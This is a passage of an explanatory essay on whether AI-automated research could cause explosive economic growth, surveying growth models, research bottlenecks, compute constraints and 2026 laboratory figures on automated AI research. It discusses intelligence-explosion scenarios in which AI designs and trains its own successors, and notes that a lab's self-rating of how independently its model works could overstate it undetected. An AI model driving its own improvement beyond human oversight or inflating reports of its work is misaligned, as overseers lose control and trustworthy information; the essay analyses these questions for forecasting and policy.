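Coefficient Giving treats a sudden acceleration of research as a possible catastrophe, but it also spends money to make the economy grow faster. It supports think tanks that work on innovation policy, campaigns to allow more housing in productive cities, and trials of new vaccines. Berger and Oehlsen cite an estimate by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar spent on research and development returns about $14 to society.

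A funder can consistently think that housing and medicine move too slowly and AI too fast, or want growth of 3% instead of 2% and still dread 30%. Whether people want to speed up change or slow it down depends on the pace they expect. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says that reasonable people who want to accelerate AI tend to think its benefits would take 50 or 100 years to spread, and hope to cut that to 35. People worried about extinction tend to think that AI could overturn society within a few years, or even a week, and would like it to take perhaps ten years.

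The benefits and the dangers come from the same research. Berger and Oehlsen concede that nobody can know the full risks of future discoveries. They quote the physicist Michael Nielsen, who points out that quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine but also helped lead to nuclear weapons.

They answer partly that safety is itself a kind of progress, and that further progress often depends on it. They note that after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public turned so strongly against nuclear power that no new American plant opened for three decades, although few sources of energy are safer. Better safety measures might have saved the industry. They accept that safety and progress sometimes conflict. For example, environmental reviews now hold up clean energy projects, and ethics boards delay low-risk research for months.

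In a report on the returns to science, Matt Clancy, a colleague of Berger and Oehlsen, compared the health and income benefits of science with the dangers that participants in a forecasting tournament expected from new technology. The benefits were much larger, provided that he set aside tail risks, the unlikely disasters with enormous effects. Berger and Oehlsen admit that there is no principled reason to set them aside, and that the funder's biosecurity team thinks the forecasts badly underestimate biological risks. For a funder concerned with existential risk, the dispute is mostly about tail risks, so the report doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

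In practice the funder makes a rough adjustment by giving about 20% of its grants for metascience (the study of how to fund and conduct science better) to work that should also help with biosecurity. Berger and Oehlsen believe this share is enough to make the whole portfolio reduce biological risk on balance, but they don't show a calculation. For that to be true, each dollar of the 20% would have to remove at least four times as much risk as the average remaining dollar adds. Their belief is a guess, but it may well be right, since better science funding affects biological weapons only indirectly.

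Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and much weaker ones to make it safe, because everyone shares the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe and a company that slows down may lose to its rivals. Berger and Oehlsen therefore put most of their AI money into guarding against the worst cases, even though they think the median outcome is likely to be very good. They add that the funder is very small compared with the whole field, so it makes more sense to fund the work others neglect than a balanced mixture. This is a sound reason to fund both vaccines and AI safety.

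It fits one of Berger and Oehlsen's own examples less well. Among the grants meant to capture AI's benefits, they list support for high-skill immigration, so that the United States and other productive democracies can draw on the best AI talent in the world. They also write that people innovate faster when they move to more productive places. If both are true, these grants should bring advanced AI somewhat sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. Perhaps having democracies develop it first is worth the lost time, but Berger and Oehlsen don't make that argument or estimate how much time would be lost.

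## How automated research could speed up economic growth, and what could stop it

### The loop that broke around 1880

For most of the last ten thousand years, economic growth led to more growth. People had ideas, such as a better plough or a hardier crop, that produced more food. The extra food kept more people alive, and more people had more ideas. Davidson calls this the ideas feedback loop, and it would explain why the growth rate of world output rose over the long run.

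The loop depends on inputs that accumulate, meaning that they grow when output grows. In farming societies, labour, capital (tools, buildings and animals) and technology all accumulated. Leaving aside the shortage of land, twice as many people with twice as many tools produce about twice as much. If their technology has also improved, they produce more than twice as much, and the next round of the loop starts from a proportionally bigger base.

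Around 1880, people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, a change called the demographic transition. Higher output still paid for more machines and more research, but it no longer led to more people. Capital and technology could not keep growth accelerating by themselves, and growth in the richest countries settled at about 2% per person a year. On this account, growth has been steady since then because the rising number of researchers has offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

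AI could restore the loop, since higher output would pay for more AI systems to take the place of the missing people. Companies will probably want more AI systems if those systems earn money, even if people in a rich society don't want more children.

Historical data alone can't show whether this will happen. Davidson's colleague David Roodman found that a simple curve fits estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE. If the curve continued, output would approach infinity by 2047, which is impossible, so the curve must stop fitting at some point. Davidson relies more on the recent trend of steady growth for near-term forecasts, because its data are better, and gives the longer trend more weight for long-term ones. Saying more requires a model of how research turns into technology.

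### The idea equation

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what economic theory implies about AI that can do essentially all work. Their starting point for research is an equation that Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, introduced in a similar form in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research input and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they make progress less than twice as fast, because they partly duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

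Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated these exponents in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For the whole American economy, they found a β of about 3.1 when they set λ at 1. The ratio λ/β, the returns to research, is then about one third, so 1% more cumulative research eventually improves technology by about a third of 1%.

Suppose AI multiplies research input by ten overnight, and the input then keeps growing at its old pace. If λ is 1, technology at first advances ten times as fast. But each advance makes the next one harder. Once technology is about 2.1 times as good as it would otherwise have been, A^β is ten times as large (2.1 to the power 3.1 is about 10), which cancels out the tenfold increase in research. Growth then returns to its old rate, but the 2.1-fold improvement in technology is permanent.

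If technology had been improving by 1% a year, the burst would immediately raise that to 10%, but the rate would fall below 3% after about ten years. By then, technology would be nearly 50% ahead of where it would otherwise have been. People would be much richer, but this isn't explosive growth in Davidson's sense.

To keep technology growing at a constant rate, research input has to keep growing. At these values, research input must rise by 3.1% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year. This is also why Davidson thinks stagnation is highly plausible. As population growth slows this century, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly, and so will income per person.

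### When research pays for more research

The tenfold jump leaves out the feedback loop, in which better technology increases the research input itself. Trammell and Korinek add the loop in the case where AI can do research but people still have to produce ordinary goods and services. With a fixed population, output then rises in proportion to technology. Capital rises in proportion to output, and because machines can now do research, research input rises with capital. So R grows in proportion to A, and substituting A for R in the equation gives:

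growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement in technology raises the growth rate, so growth accelerates. If they are equal, growth is steady. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows as technology advances, despite the loop. Acceleration therefore requires returns to research above 1, but the estimate for the whole economy is about one third. At that estimate, a doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by about 77% with automated research, compared with 88% without automation and with a fixed number of human researchers. If the population is growing, automation also raises the long-run growth rate of technology from about a third of the population's growth rate to about a half, which is too small an increase to amount to an industrial revolution.

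These returns come from a century of research by people, and AI research may work differently. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why its returns might be higher:

- As research has employed a larger share of the population, the average ability of researchers has fallen. A laboratory could instead run many copies of its best AI system. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu put the returns at about three fifths once they correct for this.
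- A human researcher has one brain, which exchanges information with other brains slowly. Extra resources for AI could go into larger, better connected systems as well as more numerous ones, and a larger system might notice useful combinations of ideas that no person could hold in mind at once.
- Returns differ greatly between industries. Semiconductor researchers have doubled the efficiency of chips about every 18 months, while their own numbers have grown only a fifth as fast. This implies returns of about 5, provided that the industry owes little to discoveries made elsewhere. Some estimates for software are above 1 too.

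However, some knowledge comes only from practical experience. Engineers learn how turbines fail by running them, and even many brilliant virtual researchers might eventually run short of such experience. Progress would then depend on how much the economy produces, not just on how much computing power the researchers have.

Even if growth doesn't keep accelerating, the initial burst could be large. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock has been doubling about every ten months. The comparison assumes software that doesn't yet exist. It also assumes that every chip is used for research, but if the stock kept doubling, a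 small fraction of it would soon be enough to run as many virtual researchers.

A burst of that size might be enough to develop machines that can do the rest of the economy's work. In this model, those machines matter more for growth than the automated researchers do.

### Machines that build machines

Machines and people currently depend on each other in production. A second excavator is of little use to a builder with one driver. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that it is no higher than 1 for capital and labour today. People are the scarce input because a society can use its output to build more machines but not more workers.

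If machines become good enough substitutes for people in all kinds of production, that limit goes away, because machines can build more machines. Suppose that each year the machines produce goods worth as much as the machines themselves, their owners reinvest 40% of the output, and 10% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 30% a year, and output soon grows at the same rate. This growth requires no new ideas. If technology improves as well, growth accelerates. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

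Automating research and production together strengthens both loops. Let α be the percentage by which output rises when there is 1% more capital, about a third today. Better technology raises output, part of that output becomes new capital, and the capital raises output again. After all the rounds, capital has grown in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)) instead of in proportion to A. The condition for accelerating growth becomes:

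λ / (1 − α) > β

With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, as before, growth accelerates if α exceeds about 0.68. So even if technology is as hard to improve as Bloom and his colleagues estimated, growth will accelerate once machines account for a little over two thirds of production in this sense. If machines can take over production entirely, α reaches 1 and growth accelerates no matter how hard new ideas are to find.

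| What AI can do | What happens to growth in the model |
|---|---|
| All research, with returns below 1 | A temporary burst, then a modestly higher rate if the population is growing |
| All research, with returns above 1 | Growth keeps accelerating |
| All production, but no research | Rapid growth, which accelerates if people keep improving technology |
| All research and all production | Growth keeps accelerating, even with low returns to research |

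If growth kept accelerating in this way, known as hyperbolic growth, output would become infinite at a definite date. Something has to stop it before then, and natural resources are the obvious candidate. Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will be a serious limit soon. Payments for natural resources make up less than 5% of income, and the world uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. In a version of the model with full automation of production, a fixed stock of land that earns 5% of income, and technology improving by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year, compared with 1.5% without automation. Over a longer period, resources could become a much tighter constraint and slow growth again.

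This ranking raises a difficulty for Karnofsky's choice of milestone. Robots that could do all ordinary work would probably transform the economy even if people still did the research, whereas automated innovation alone might not. However, designing robots and finding cheaper ways to build them is research, so automated innovation should bring automated production closer. Trammell and Korinek similarly say that a temporary acceleration could become permanent by hastening full automation. Their model doesn't show how much time would pass between automated innovation and automated production, and it could be long if factories, power stations and mines take decades to build.

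### How bottlenecks limit research

Research has its own scarce inputs. An AI system might propose a thousand new drugs in an afternoon, but a laboratory still has to make them, test them on animals and wait for the results.

The simplest way to see the effect is to split research into two inputs with equal weight. One is thinking, which AI can supply, and the other is everything else, such as experiments, which stays fixed. Let the elasticity of substitution between them be 0.7. If thinking increases by a factor of X while the other input stays at 1, research output is:

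(½ × X^(−0.43) + ½)^(−2.33)

Output is 1 when X is 1. Ten times as much thinking raises it to 2.4, a hundred times to 3.7, and a thousand times to 4.5. As X grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output approaches 5.0. An unlimited supply of AI researchers therefore makes research only about five times as productive until the other input grows. Five times the research input eventually makes technology only about 1.7 times better than it would have been, according to the idea equation with Bloom's β.

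This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. It is 2 when the elasticity is 0.5 and 512 when the elasticity is 0.9, and there is no ceiling when the elasticity is 1. Nobody has measured the elasticity between AI researchers and experiments, because until recently there were no AI researchers, so an economist who assumes 0.5 and an enthusiast who assumes 0.9 can reach very different conclusions from the same equation.

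The calculation also assumes that the scarce input can't move. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a more detailed model, which Trammell and Korinek restate, with a long list of tasks that are all necessary. Machines can do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. When machines take over a task, the people who used to do it join the remaining ones, so human effort concentrates where it is still scarce. If machines are unlimited and do a share b of the tasks, output relative to a world of human labour alone is:

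(1 / (1 − b))^(1 / (1 − elasticity))

At an elasticity of 0.7, automating half the tasks multiplies output by about 10 instead of 5, because twice as many people now work on each remaining task. Automating 90% multiplies it by more than 2,000. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, automating half the tasks multiplies output by 4, automating 90% by 100 and automating 99% by 10,000. Karnofsky's worry that the last 1% might hold everything back looks less serious in this model, because everyone would be working on that 1%. But the model assumes that all tasks are equally important and that anyone can do any of them. More staff won't speed up the last 1% if it consists of waiting for patients to respond to a treatment.

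The model can also explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth accelerate, which some people raise as an objection. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a constant rate, so automation can continue for a very long time without acceleration. Growth would accelerate if the fraction automated each year rose, or if every task were automated.

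The economist Benjamin Jones, whose estimate of the return on research spending Berger and Oehlsen cite, applies the same reasoning to individual fields. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. How much AI speeds up the laboratory's work depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. These factors may be quite different for writing software and for treating cancer.

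He finds that making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of the research budget. As AI improves at a fixed set of tasks, that share falls, because the laboratory spends less on those tasks and moves the savings to tasks only people can do. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and an AI can do half of the tasks, at first no more cheaply than people. If it becomes a hundred times more cost-effective, progress speeds up by a factor of 3.3, and the machines' share of the budget falls from 50% to 9%. Making the AI infinitely good at those tasks would raise the factor only to 4. Extending the AI to more kinds of task would therefore help far more than improving it at the tasks it can already do well.

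By definition, automated innovation leaves no research task that only a person can do. But things the definition doesn't cover can still limit research, such as the time a cell culture takes to grow or the number of telescopes in the world. An AI system could pass Karnofsky's test completely and still face a ceiling like the fivefold one above.

### Too many researchers at once

Another difficulty is that the idea equation allows any speed of progress, given enough researchers, even when λ is below 1 and doubling their number less than doubles the speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible. In his example, however many of today's engineers try to make a robot factory more productive, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one improvement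 before starting on the next.

Two teams that write the same paper produce little more than one team would. More researchers therefore help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. In AI research, one computation often has to wait for another to finish, and a million AI researchers would need to avoid repeating one another's experiments. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" for whatever raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. One example is an accurate factory simulator, which would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Another is the software Anthropic has developed to coordinate teams of AI agents.

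Growth after automation then depends on how fast this coordinating technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still accelerates, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, with no further acceleration.

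Automated researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. Trammell therefore thinks automation could bring a large one-time improvement, and he still considers a technological explosion the probable result. He suggests measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and seeing when extra agents stop helping. The experiment would cost little compared with the stakes, and he reports that researchers have barely studied the question.

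The need for profit might also limit the pace of innovation. A company invests in a new process because it expects to earn money before a rival comes up with something better. If innovations arrive ever faster, each one earns money for a shorter time, and eventually the investment is not worth making. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which this effect, rather than a shortage of researchers, limits growth, so automating research may not speed it up. The argument seems weaker if one company or government owns most of the AI researchers, because it would have fewer rivals.

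### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Davidson was checking a forecast by Cotra that put the probability of transformative AI at roughly 80% by 2100. He offered three arguments for taking explosive growth seriously. First, the broken ideas loop could start again with AI in place of people. Second, many models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the last century also predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. The third argument doesn't depend on trusting any such model. Growth has sped up greatly in the past, and 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another acceleration.

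The first two arguments overlap, as Davidson says, because both rely on increasing returns to inputs that accumulate. If bottlenecks defeat one, they will probably defeat the other. The third is independent but weak, since it shows only that the probability isn't close to zero.

Economists who had forecast growth to 2100 disagreed with Davidson. In the most thorough survey he could find, their average estimate for annual growth in world output per person was 2.1%, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that the average would be below 5%. He replied that the respondents did not consider themselves great experts on the question, that the survey included data only for the twentieth century, and that nobody had asked them about extreme outcomes. An economist could also expect explosive growth in the 2090s and still give an answer below 5%, though probably few of them had this in mind.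 Seventy-five years of growth at 2%, followed by five years at 30%, average less than 4% a year.

Davidson considered the objections, including diminishing returns to research and tasks that are hard to automate, and found some of them partly convincing. He still concluded that explosive growth is plausible. This left Cotra's forecast viable, but it is much weaker than the claim that automated research will cause explosive growth.

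### Weak links

*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023), by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, is one of the best-known replies to such forecasts. They argue that AI's effect on growth will depend on the problems that are hardest for it, not the ones it solves first. When an industry becomes very productive, its products get cheap and it shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming has done in rich countries. Growth then depends more and more on the industries that have improved least. Ramani and Wang also expect technical obstacles, such as manual skills and unwritten knowledge, and social ones, such as regulation and professions that protect their work.

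Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, develops the economic part of this objection, although he thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. He observes that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, yet they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls the steps that still need a person weak links, and he thinks growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. The practical conclusion, that AI will have only modest effects on growth for at least a decade or two, is the title of a post on the blog Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

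*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary draft, models the American economy task by task and finds that the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people at the same kinds of task. Automation therefore raises productivity mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. According to a summary by Princeton (2026), automation accounts for around half of past growth, and AI may deliver explosive growth, but after a delay of 75 years.

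The delay depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over tasks. Bayesian Investor's critical blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) points out that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, in which all kinds of machine improve as quickly as computer chips have. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mostly because he thinks automation will come earlier than they assume. Jones and Tonetti can use historical data to estimate how much bottlenecks have slowed growth, but not how soon AI will remove them.

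Charles Jones argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers forward. This should worry a funder more than the slow growth reassures it. AI has to become good at nearly everything to make everyone richer, but one skill might be enough to cause a disaster, because breaking a single link in a chain does great damage. For example, a malicious person could use an AI that was superb only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

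In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the feedback condition to an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one raises productivity in the others. Better chips, for example, help people write better software. Growth accelerates if two feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the technological loop, research sectors make each other more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. A sector can therefore take part in explosive growth even if its own returns are low.

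In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation of the other sectors produce, within six years, a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite in the model. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would probably accept this condition, but they doubt that it will be met soon. The meaning of "explosive" growth has also changed since 2021. The term now refers to a growth rate that keeps rising, whatever its level. Growth that rose from 2% to 3% over a century might therefore qualify, though it would be far below Davidson's original threshold of 30%.

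### A thousandfold disagreement

In her 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes forecasts of peak growth under AI that differ by a factor of about a thousand. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) takes its low-end example from Jones and Tonetti's paper, where output is 4% higher by 2040. That is about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. A thousand times as much would be 300% a year, which would quadruple the economy annually.

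Coey attributes most of the divergence to bottlenecks, which economists regard as a serious constraint on growth. This one disagreement can produce such a wide range of forecasts because it determines which inputs are fixed in the model. If people still do many essential things, their labor is a fixed input that limits how much even an excellent AI tool can add. But if AI and robots do everything, including building the chip factories and power stations, only land and energy are fixed, and growth leads to more growth. There is little room for a forecast between the two, because a feedback loop that is slightly too weak fades away, while a slightly stronger one keeps accelerating.

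Current growth figures do little to settle the disagreement. Trammell and Korinek report that growth is not rising and that machines and people still depend on each other in production, as the sceptics would expect. But they add that a growth explosion starting in research would barely show in economic statistics beforehand, so someone who expects one within a few years would predict the same figures today.

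## Automating AI research compared with automating all research

Karnofsky defined automated innovation for science and technology in general, so it covers medicine, energy and materials as much as computing. The figures that AI companies now publish cover something narrower, how much of their own research their AI systems can do. People often conflate the two, partly because Karnofsky's own argument relies on AI research. In his account, progress takes off because AI that can do research finds better and cheaper ways to make more AI.

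Automating all research includes automating AI research, but AI research could be automated on its own. For example, a company might have AI systems that design, train and test their own successors without help but can't run a clinical trial or work out why a new kind of battery catches fire. Automating AI research would lead to automating the rest of science only if it made AI progress much faster and the resulting AI was also good at other kinds of research.

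AI research may well be automated before other research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include academic computer scientists and senior staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, gives several reasons to expect this. The work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, automation would give a company a big advantage over its rivals, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. Cell biology has few of these features, so the reasons to expect AI research to be automated first are also reasons to doubt that other fields will follow quickly.

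### Three feedback loops

Davidson's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind the next AI. In the chip design loop, it designs better chips, which can run more AI or larger models. In the chip production loop, it makes more chips by taking over the whole supply chain, from raw materials to finished data centres.

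| Loop | What AI has to automate | What the loop needs from the physical world |
|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Existing chips and electricity, and time to run experiments and train models |
| Chip design | Semiconductor research as well | Factories that can make the new designs, and time to retool them and replace older chips |
| Chip production | Most of the research and labour behind chips, factory equipment and power | New mines, factories, power stations and data centres, and people or robots to build them |

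Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use improved software in its next research project almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The software loop could therefore run fastest. Its gains may also run out first, because there must be some limit to what software can achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

The chip production loop is the closest of the three to automated innovation. It is a special case of machines building machines in Trammell and Korinek's growth model. To drive this loop, AI would have to solve problems in optics, chemistry, mining and construction, and then people or machines would have to do the physical work. The software loop requires neither, so it could in principle start while AI was still poor at most sciences.

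### The argument for a software intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, even with a fixed stock of chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case for one in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI systems that could handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions and designing experiments to testing and refining new systems. A summary of the paper by Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, says the evidence suggests that the feedback from AI improving AI could then overcome diminishing returns.

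If an improvement in efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, the larger workforce can look for the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easier ones are gone. Progress speeds up if the returns to research are above 1, the same threshold as in the growth models. At returns of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last at returns of 1.2, 28% less at 1.9, and 19% more at 0.8.

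The threshold matters because these changes compound. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about nine years at 1.2 and within less than four at 1.9, though in practice software would reach some limit first. At 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put the returns between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if returns stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed it down.

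They also say the workforce would start out very large. Once AI systems can do AI research as well as experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies employ now.

But the historical estimates may not apply to a world with a fixed stock of chips. Past researchers improved software while their companies were rapidly buying more computing power, and the two may be connected. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Some improvements seem to help only at large scale. If most improvements are like this, software progress would slow when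 the supply of computing power stopped growing, however many researchers there were.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for other kinds of algorithms and might find them. Nobody has tried doing research with a fixed stock at a leading company, so we can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right.

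### Whether experiments on scarce chips would limit it

New training methods have to be tested, and tests use chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments than before, most of the researchers would be waiting to run theirs. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, among others, think this shortage would prevent a software explosion. Others argue that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose them more carefully and learn more from small ones.

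Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from how these companies responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, so companies should have moved heavily towards it if the two inputs replace each other easily.

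In the first model, researchers and computing power could substitute for each other. When staff became 1% more expensive relative to computing power, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6%. With an elasticity that high, extra AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips, so a software explosion would be possible if the returns to research were high enough.

The second model accounts for AI models getting larger. Researchers who learned something useful from an experiment on a small model in 2016 might learn little from it about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore measured research computing by the number of near-full-sized experiments a company could run. They estimated the elasticity at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of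 experiments rises too. A software explosion could then happen only if ideas became so much easier to find as software improved that human researchers could have set it off on their own. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two models. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and some of the wages come from job adverts. Most seriously, Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power used for training. As a result, the number of full-sized experiments, which the second model is about, never changes in their data.

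Later evidence makes that assumption look less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI devoted about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but two estimates this far apart for the same company give little reason to be confident that it did. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the newer paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

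Researchers may be able to get around the shortage even if the second model is correct. If they can predict how a method will work in a full-sized model from a test one thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful tests. People already make some predictions of this kind. But a single improvement in prediction raises the limit only once, so for progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to get the same information from smaller tests.

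An episode at OpenAI gives some idea of how scarce chips are now. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips assigned to that class of model for one kind of training fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers working on other models quickly took up about 85% of the freed chips. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. The figures don't measure how valuable those experiments were, so we can't tell from them how much the shortage slows progress.

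Companies could answer the question more directly by randomly giving research teams different amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but note that it would be expensive. Running it with AI agents instead of human teams would be cheaper, and would also test the kind of worker the argument is about.

### More capable researchers or more of them

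Most models of a software explosion begin when AI can do all AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines the period before that point. He objects that the standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

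His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the company has ever more AI researchers that can do the same limited set of tasks, and the remaining tasks limit progress. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers must cover more and more tasks. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more can't have more than 2,000 researchers' worth of effort until efficiency improves, however versatile the AI becomes.

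Tadepalli estimated capability from tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long skilled humans take to do the software and research tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, and this length has doubled every four to seven months. He took the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies. His central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. The ranges are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When he ran the model many times with values drawn from across the uncertainty, 49% of the runs produced an explosion.

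That 49% shouldn't be read as the probability of an explosion, because the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out any shortage of chips for training and experiments, which Whitfill and Wu were studying, and including that shortage could only make an explosion less likely. The model is more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

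Training time may separately limit how fast AI can improve itself. In the simplest equations, a better AI starts improving its successor instantly, but developers have to train that better AI first, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If every round of improvement took three months, there could be only four a year, however clever the researchers were. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite at a definite date unless the time per round falls rapidly towards zero, though it can still be faster than exponential. Companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from the beginning, which takes less time, but nobody knows how far that can go.

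### A path instead of a threshold

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson replaced the single milestone of automated innovation with a transition period. His model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to being able to do 100%. In the model, companies spend more on chips during this period, and both chips and software improve. AI that can do only some of the work already speeds up the rest.

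This takes account of Karnofsky's worry about the last 1% of tasks by including the period before AI can do them. As a simple example, if AI researchers are plentiful, people can move freely to the tasks that AI can't do, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, then automating a fifth of research tasks raises research output by 56%. That increase is too small to be called an explosion, but it would make every later stage come sooner.

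Even if full automation is some way off, that is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it completely. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models that included a case about automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked this possibility.

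Davidson's 20% is a share of tasks across the whole economy, so the percentages that laboratories publish aren't comparable with his. A company could automate nearly all of its own research while AI did only a small part of the work of nurses, builders and lawyers.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its research and development that its Claude models "lead", meaning they complete it with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate how independently Claude worked. If they tend to overestimate this, the reported share will be too high, and outsiders can't easily detect the error.

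A share can also be misleading when the total is changing. Suppose the people at a laboratory complete 100 tasks a month, and AI then takes on 35 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now leads 26% of the tasks, but people are still doing as much as before. How closely this matches Anthropic's situation depends on how its index weights large and small tasks. Even so, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in five months is fast under any weighting.

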